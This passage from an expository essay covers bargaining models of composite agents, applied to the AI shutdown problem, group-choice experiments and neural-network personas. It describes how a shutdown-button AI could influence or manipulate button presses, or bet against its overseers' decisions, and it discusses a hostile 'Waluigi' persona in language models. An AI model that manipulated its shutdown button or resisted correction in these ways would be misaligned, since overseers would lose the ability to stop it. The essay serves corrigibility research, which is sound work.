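The proof uses an imaginary coin. Suppose the coin determines whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility is the right one to pursue, choosing the first player for both with probability w₁ and the second for both with probability w₂ = 1 − w₁. An ordinary agent that believed in this coin would maximise w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], which is what a Pareto-optimal policy does. As evidence comes in, the agent learns by Bayes' rule which way the coin probably landed, and its priorities shift with its beliefs. If the players share all their beliefs, no observation favours either of them, so the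 weights stay fixed and we get Harsanyi's weighted sum.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If Alice gets the cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27.

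A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half and each gets 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets all of it if her share is above 2/3, and Bob gets all of it if her share is below 1/3. Ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 don't help, because either Alice or Bob still can't expect more than 20. With Critch's rule and equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's share to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so she gets all of it.

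This plan follows both players' preferences, but the bet lowers their total utility from 40 to 30, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. If the true odds are even, each player averages 15. Both agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

For this reason some economists have weakened the unanimity requirement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities, and find that the group then averages their beliefs and utilities. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to learn by Bayes' rule. He finds that it must then add its members' utilities and take a geometric average of their beliefs. With equal weights, both methods put the chance of a red cake at one half, and the robot cuts the cake in two.

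Neither method would work for the shutdown AI. A geometric average of 0 and 1 is 0, so a press and no press would both get probability 0, which is impossible. An ordinary average gives 1/2, but it leaves the AI with one fixed mixture of the two utility functions, so after a press the AI would still weigh its task against shutting down.

Critch's rule does better. The task subagent plans as if a press had probability 0, so after a press its weight is multiplied by 0 and the shutdown subagent takes over. The shutdown subagent plans as if a press were certain, so if there is no press, its weight is multiplied by 0 and the task subagent takes over. Critch's theorem therefore requires the bet that Wentworth and Lorell expected the subagents to make, with the button in place of the imaginary coin.

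### Odds that come from bargaining power

Before anyone touches the button, an AI that wastes nothing by its subagents' lights maximises

w · E[u₁ | do(unpressed)] + (1 − w) · E[u₂ | do(pressed)]

where u₁ is the task utility, u₂ is the shutdown utility and w is the task subagent's share of the weight. An ordinary agent that cared about u₁ without a press and u₂ after one, and thought that a press had probability 1 − w, would maximise the same thing. So Wentworth's claim is right, provided that the subagents bargain over a whole policy. The AI acts like an expected-utility maximiser, and its probability of a press is the shutdown subagent's share of the weight. With equal weights that is 1/2, whatever the true chance.

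This can cost money. Suppose each subagent gains one unit of utility for every dollar the AI has in the case it plans for, and that the true chance of a press is 1%. An outsider offers to pay the AI $3 if there is a press and collect $2 if there isn't. With equal weights, the AI scores this at ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 and wants to accept. On average it will lose

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = $1.95

The task subagent would veto this bet on its own, since it is certain of losing $2. But suppose the AI could also start a project that earns $3 if there is no press and loses $2 if there is one. The shutdown subagent would veto the project on its own. Together, the bet and the project earn $1 either way, so both subagents agree to the package. The project alone would have earned $2.95 on average, so the AI gives up an average of $1.95 to the outsider to get the shutdown subagent's consent.

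The AI would refuse the bet if the shutdown subagent had only 1% of the weight. Designers could try to match the weights to the true chance of a press, but that chance will change as people learn about the AI. If the weights follow that chance, the AI again has something to gain by changing it.

One could also describe the equal-weight AI as having the correct belief, 1%, and counting each unit of shutdown utility 99 times as much as a unit of task utility. Its choices would be the same. Seidenfeld and his co-authors warned about this ambiguity, but it does not affect the outsider's profit.

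A commenter on the proposal pointed out a worse problem. Each subagent treats the button as unconnected to the people who press it, so the AI will bet against that connection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer will decide to press the button, and that the button always does what the engineer decides. An outsider offers the AI a bet that pays it $20 if the decision and the button don't match and costs it $1 if they do. The task subagent thinks the button will stay up regardless, so it sees a 10% chance of a mismatch and expects to gain 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = $1.10. The shutdown subagent thinks the button will go down regardless, so it sees a 90% chance of a mismatch and expects to gain $17.90. Neither vetoes the bet, and the AI loses $1 every time because the decision and the button always match.

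Wentworth said that some inefficiency might be acceptable, but suggested a patch. The designers could add a third subagent that has ordinary beliefs and cares only about making money from bets with the other two. It would take the outsider's side of both bets, so the money would stay inside the AI and the AI's odds would become more accurate. Wentworth had no argument either way on whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. It might, because the third subagent would know that the AI can affect the button and would have bet money on the result.

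The problem grows with the number of possible press times. For a button that someone could press at any moment, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each possible time of the first press, plus one that plans as if no one will ever press it. With ten possible days and equal weights, the AI would start out acting as if the chance of a press were 10/11, and all eleven subagents would have to agree on everything it did.

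### Where the work stands in 2026

Researchers have mostly pursued other approaches since then. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses no subagents and instead modifies a single goal so that the AI accepts changes to that goal. The method applies to any starting goal. In an earlier result, AIs accept shutdown because they are unsure what a human wants, but this works only if they are already trying to serve that human.

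*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five utility functions, but it ranks them in strict order, with the ordinary task last, instead of having them bargain. It proves that in a single step the best policy leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The ranking ensures that no gain in task utility can outweigh a loss of safety, which bargaining can't guarantee. A strict ranking violates continuity, like the earlier composite in which one subagent counted only when the other was indifferent, but here the violation is arguably intended. If the utilities are bounded, a weighted sum with very unequal weights can come close to the same behaviour without breaking any axiom.

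Thornley's design, which relies on incomplete preferences, is still the one most similar to the two-subagent AI. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how such an agent could still manipulate its button without changing the overall chance of a press, by causing presses when it has little to lose from being shut down and preventing them when it has a lot to lose. The pizza contract likewise kept the chance of anchovy constant while improving everything else. The subagents that Wentworth and Lorell describe gain nothing from such an exchange as long as they keep their assumptions about the button.

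*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the problem by replacing the button with any request to shut down, letting the right response depend on the circumstances, and dropping the rule against causing such requests. An AI about to cause a catastrophe, for example, perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Under this version, A.H.'s composite with m = 0.3 no longer fails just because it wants the button pressed, although an AI that neglects its task to get itself switched off would still be of little use.

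## Compare the models with real groups and divided minds

The shutdown AI is hypothetical, but economists have run laboratory studies of how couples and committees make risky choices. The results are hard to compare with the models because the models assume that every subagent satisfies the VNM axioms, and real people often don't. If a couple violates independence, the cause may be how they bargain, or each partner might have violated it when choosing alone.

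### How consistent is one person?

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, asked people to spread a budget over three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely situations. Each person did this 50 times at different prices. The researchers then scored each person by how far the budgets had to shrink before that person's choices became consistent. A score of 0.95 means the person may have wasted up to 5% of the money.

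When the only requirement was that some utility function fit the choices, 63% of people scored above 0.95. The share fell to 28% when the function also had to respect dominance, which means preferring a lottery to another if it is at least as likely to pay at least any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. It fell to 16% when the function had to be an expected utility. So most of the people who failed the expected-utility test had also failed the dominance test, which doesn't require independence.

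Some of these failures are deliberate. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave 237 people, mostly undergraduates, choices that might tempt them to break an axiom, for example to avoid regret. The shares who violated an axiom at least once were 52% for dominance, 28% for transitivity and 40% for a form of independence. The participants then saw each axiom next to their choices and could revise the choices, their opinion of the axiom, or both. In 70% of the violations that had a clear interpretation, people kept their choices and rejected the axiom. The other 30% were mistakes, which people corrected once they saw them.

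### Pairs, couples and committees

Most experiments on groups look for the common-ratio effect, which is related to Allais's paradox. Suppose lottery S gives €18 for certain and lottery R gives a good chance of €24.50. Dividing both chances of winning by four mixes each lottery with the same 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same choice as before. But many people choose S at the original odds and R at the reduced odds.

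Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested pairs of students, who had to agree on a lottery and on how to divide the winnings. The pairs' inconsistencies followed nearly the same pattern as those of individuals. With one exception, working in a pair did not make the students themselves more consistent. Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, found almost no evidence that teams follow expected utility theory better than individuals do.

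Students paired at random have no history of bargaining with each other. For *An experiment on risky choice amongst households*, Bateman and Munro (2005) recruited 76 couples from the Norwich area who lived together and had been couples for 11 years on average. The partners first made choices in separate rooms, then predicted each other's choices, and finally chose together. Each lottery specified what each partner would receive, with prizes of up to £80, and the experimenters played out one task per couple for real money.

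Bateman and Munro compared 33 pairs of tasks in which expected utility theory predicts no difference, covering couples' separate choices, predictions and joint choices. In 32 pairs, the difference went in the direction usually found with individuals, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Couples deciding together violated the theory in the same ways as people deciding alone, although they were more cautious.

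One of the violations Bateman and Munro looked for resembles the puzzle about the concert ticket. When a lottery is a mixture of two others, *a* and *e*, people often choose the mixture over *a*, and *a* over *e*, which suggests that they prefer the mixture to either part. This pattern also appeared when partners chose separately, so a couple's preference for a mixture isn't necessarily evidence of how the couple bargains.

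A group can also be less consistent than its members. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, explain how majority voting can cause this. Suppose one member of a committee of three always chooses S, another always chooses R, and the third makes the inconsistent choices, S and then R. S wins the first vote and R wins the second, so the committee is inconsistent although two of its members are not. If 30% of people always choose S, 30% always choose R and 40% switch from S to R, then 57% of randomly formed committees of three will switch. Majority voting preserves independence when every member satisfies it, but when some members don't, violations can be more common among committees than among individuals.

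Baillon and colleagues observed this with 156 students in groups of three. Students in the majority-vote groups first chose alone and switched from S to R in 39% of common-ratio tasks. Their groups then switched in 56%. In groups that had to be unanimous, the share rose from 45% to 59%. In a control treatment, where students kept choosing alone, it stayed at 39%. Simulated votes based on the students' earlier choices produced much the same results as the real groups, so voting caused the increase and discussion made little difference.

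Discussion did help when one option dominated the other but the layout hid this. Groups in which someone pointed out the dominance chose correctly more often, and their members continued to do so when they chose alone again. One person can explain to another why choosing a dominated option is a mistake. Violating independence is often not a mistake in that sense, as the participants who rejected the axioms show, so it's not surprising that discussion doesn't correct it.

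Results differ across studies. *Joint Decisions and the Allais Paradox* reports significantly fewer violations of independence among pairs than among individuals, but in short surveys with small hypothetical payouts. Even in individuals, the common-ratio effect can appear, disappear or reverse depending on the experimenter's choice of design, according to *How common is the common-ratio effect?* Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) add that some randomness in people's choices seems inevitable, which makes an inconsistent pair of choices harder to interpret. Still, the experiments with real stakes give little reason to expect a group to satisfy independence when its members don't.

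Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the bargaining models. *Testing economic models of the household* (Bateman and Munro, 2003) reports that many of couples' joint choices violated the Pareto principle, which requires respecting what both partners prefer. Pairs who share a risky prize also don't always divide it efficiently, as they could by letting the less cautious partner carry more of the risk. In *A Simple Risk-Sharing Experiment*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (2004) had suspected that fairness was the reason, but concluded that having to choose between gambles distracts the partners from dividing the chosen one well. Real couples may therefore not meet the assumption that subagents waste nothing, which underlies nearly every bargaining rule we have used and the argument that a single bargain over policies maximises a weighted sum.

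### Three bags and a costly compromise

In *What Price Compromise?* (2006), Bone, Hey and Suckling tested Nash's rule directly. Two people must agree on one of three bags, and a ball is then drawn from it. The first person wins a prize if the ball is yellow, and the second wins one if it is blue. Neither wins anything if the ball is red or if they can't agree. Bag A contains six yellow balls and two blue, Bag B contains two yellow and six blue, and Bag C contains four yellow, four blue and two red.

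| | Bag A | Bag B | Bag C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's chance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Second person's chance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Nash product | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.16 |
| Smaller chance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Sum of chances | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

Bag C is a compromise, but its red balls lower its value. Nash's rule doesn't select it, and giving one person more bargaining power doesn't change that, because any change in the weights makes either A or B score even higher. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules both select C because they depend on how well the worse-off person does.

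A composite that satisfies the VNM axioms and would rather somebody won than nobody would not choose Bag C. Let u₁ and u₂ be the composite's utilities for the first and second person winning, and let the red ball have a utility of 0. The expected utilities of Bags A and B add up to u₁ + u₂, so the better bag has an expected utility of at least 0.5(u₁ + u₂). Bag C has an expected utility of only 0.4(u₁ + u₂).

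If the two people could toss a coin between A and B, each would have a 50% chance and nobody would want C. Bone and colleagues prevented this. Their students negotiated anonymously by computer, taking turns to propose a bag, and didn't know how much either prize was worth until the end, so they couldn't easily agree to share the money afterwards. Each time someone rejected a proposal, the talks had a 15% chance of ending with nothing.

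In this version, 32 students took part in 64 negotiations, changing partners between rounds. They agreed on Bag C in 46 negotiations (72%) and on Bag A or B in 11%. The rest ended without agreement. Every student accepted Bag C at least once. When one student proposed Bag A because it had no red balls, the partner replied that "reds are a fair price to pay for equality".

The students' concern for each other would not explain this, because it would make Bag C a worse choice under Nash's rule. Suppose each person values the other's win half as much as their own. Bag A is then worth 0.875 to the first person and 0.625 to the second, for a product of 0.547, while Bag C is worth 0.6 to each, for a product of 0.36. Someone who cares about the other person has more reason to dislike drawing a red ball, since it helps neither of them.

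With only one red ball in Bag C, each person's chance is 4/9 and the product is 0.198, so Nash's rule allows the compromise, though the VNM axioms still don't. The students chose C in 66% of these negotiations, slightly less often than when it had two red balls. If they had been maximising any Nash product, they should not have chosen C when it had two.

So the smaller-gain rules predict these pairs' choices far better than the product or the sum does. But the students may not have been following any rule about gains, since choosing the even option is also a simple way to avoid a breakdown. The partner who considered the red balls a fair sacrifice also warned that they would never agree on the other two bags. The protocol clearly mattered too. In two further treatments, each rejection had an 85% chance of ending the talks, which gave the first proposer a great advantage. Bag C's share fell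 to 53% with one red ball and 34% with two.

### Sharing chances with someone else

In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) instead gave one person in each pair all the power. That person could give some of their own chances of winning a prize to a passive recipient. In one condition, the two had separate draws, so both could win. In the competitive condition, only one could win.

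In the competitive condition, someone who cares only about final outcomes has no reason to share their chance of winning, however generous they are. The only outcomes are "I win" and "the other person wins", and an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to both. It should therefore keep the whole chance or give it all away, unless it is indifferent between the two outcomes. A substantial fraction of the participants shared anyway, like Machina's mother, who preferred to toss a coin for the treat.

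This supports some rule that rewards spreading chances around. But participants shared less in the competitive condition than in the others, which counts against the Nash product. The product depends only on each person's expected utility, so if people care only about their own prizes, it is unaffected by whether both can win at once. The same is true of the sum of square roots that Segal prefers, and of the rules based on the smaller gain. Krawczyk and Le Lec conclude that a good theory must combine fairness in chances with fairness in outcomes.

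This is evidence about one person's sense of fairness, since the recipient had no say. It shows that people can violate independence for Diamond's reason, but not that two people who bargain will do so.

### One mind with two criteria

We can also use bargaining to model a single person. Suppose Ana is looking for a flat and cares about size and distance from work. One flat is large but far from work, and another is small but close. If neither criterion matters more to her, the two flats tie.

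The estate agent then shows Ana a third flat, a little smaller than the large one and even farther away. She won't take it, but it can break the tie. Suppose she scores each flat on each criterion by counting how many of the other flats it beats, then chooses the flat whose lower score is highest.

| | Beats on size | Beats on distance | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Central flat | 0 | 2 | 0 |
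| Third flat | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She takes the large flat. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and marketers exploit it by offering decoys. In the compromise effect, the third option is instead a tiny studio next to her office. She then takes the central flat because it ranks second on both criteria, while the other two flats each rank last on one.

The economists Geoffroy de Clippel and Kfir Eliaz derived both effects in 2012 from a bargain of this kind between two criteria. A shopper whose preferences change with the menu may therefore be following an orderly procedure. The shopper still violates the VNM axioms when treated as an agent with one set of preferences, for the same reason that a couple following a menu-dependent rule does.

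The effects also distinguish the rules. If the criteria's utilities and the disagreement point stay fixed, Nash's rule produces neither effect, because adding an option that it doesn't select can't change its choice. Kalai-Smorodinsky can produce the compromise effect, as when adding the option (0, 1) made the couple switch from (1, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.7), which had become the middle option for both of them. But it can't produce the attraction effect, because a decoy that is worse than the large flat in every way doesn't raise the best available level of either criterion.

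### With enough selves, almost anything fits

It is easy to go too far with this kind of explanation. Suppose somebody's choices among four options, a, b, c and d, form whatever cycles you like. In 1953, David McGarvey showed how to reproduce any such pattern of pairwise choices with majority voting. To make a beat b, add two selves with these rankings:

- a, b, c, d
- d, c, a, b

Two selves agree that a is better than b and disagree about every other pair, so their votes on the other pairs cancel out. With two such selves for each of the six pairs, twelve selves reproduce the whole pattern of choices. This works for every possible pattern, so we learn nothing about a person by finding twelve selves that fit their choices.

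In 2015, Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen studied a broad class of models in which several selves combine their utilities in a way that can depend on the menu of options. These models rule out very little behavior when the number of selves is unlimited. Capping the number limits how much inconsistency they can explain.

Whether a group of selves can have cyclic preferences depends on both the number of selves and the rule for combining their preferences. Three selves are enough to produce a cycle under majority voting, but a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights is itself a single utility function, so it can't produce a cycle with any number of selves.

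We therefore have to fix both the number of subagents and their rule before looking at the behaviour we want to explain. The model of Ana's flat hunting does this, so her choices could prove it wrong. For example, it predicts that adding a decoy will never lead her to choose the central flat if the decoy is worse than the large flat on both criteria but worse than the central flat on at most one. But we can't predict anything from the claim that a smoker is "really two subagents" until we say what each wants and how they settle their disagreements.

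### Subagents inside a neural network

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo do specify a rule. They treat an agent as a probability distribution P over outcomes, such as the next word a language model will write. The agent's utility for an outcome is log P(outcome), so outcomes it is more likely to produce have higher utility. They choose this function because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of real text.

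A composite then combines its members by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, we multiply together the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

The weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant. So the composite's utility function has the form in Harsanyi's theorem, although here the members' utilities come from their own probabilities.

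A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. With only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both benefit. Suppose the first gives outcome A probability x and the second gives it a higher probability y. The pooled probability lies between x and y, so it is higher than the first member's and lower than the second's. The first gains only if it favours A, which requires x to be above 1/2, and the second gains only if it favours the other outcome, which requires y to be below 1/2. These conditions can't both hold, because y is greater than x.

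A third outcome gives the members something to agree on. Suppose two parts of a language model are choosing a drink for a character in a story, with equal weights:

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa | First part's expected utility | Second part's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 | – |
| Second part alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | – | −0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
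| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

Each part gives almost no probability to the other's second choice, and the pool moves most of the probability on those drinks to tea, which both parts like best, so both are better off. The simple average leaves tea's probability unchanged and makes each part's least favourite drink ten times as likely.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that averaging never lets one member gain without another losing. An average of different distributions is always more spread out than those distributions are on average, and it departs from what each member favours. They compare averaging to picking a dictator at random, which is what the paperclip and staple makers did when they tossed a coin for the new AI's goal. Both founders gained from the toss because the alternative was war, whereas the alternative to averaging is for each member to act alone and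 get its own way every time.

This difference limits what we can learn about bargaining from the theorems. Both parts in the example would do better still if the character always drank tea, which has a utility of −0.22. A VNM agent with either part's utility function would choose tea every time, but in this model each agent picks outcomes at random, in proportion to its probabilities. The members gain from pooling partly because the composite is more decisive than they are.

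Even with three or more outcomes, agents can't always agree, because some groups have no set of positive weights that makes every member better off. An agent can also gain by joining a composite while a part of that agent loses, much as a union can benefit from a deal that hurts some of its members.

The best-known application is the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. Suppose training gives more weight to a benevolent persona, "Luigi", but keeps the model's overall behaviour almost the same. Unless another persona that leans the same way loses weight, an opposed one, "Waluigi", must gain some to offset the change. This conclusion depends heavily on the behaviour staying almost the same. The paper justifies that assumption by citing the penalties that developers often use to stop a model from drifting during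 fine-tuning. It also proves that, at least for small changes, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only reinforcing the good one.

None of this shows that a given network contains such personas, and the paper treats their names as heuristic. It also proves that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be the pool of any number of different subagents, which is a reason for caution. For example, if the agent's distribution is P and it has two subagents with equal weights, we can choose almost any distribution P₁ for the first and set the second, P₂, proportional to P²/P₁, and the pool will be P. Requiring every subagent to benefit excludes some decompositions. An agent that gives every outcome the same probability has no decomposition that meets this requirement, because no subagent can gain by joining it.
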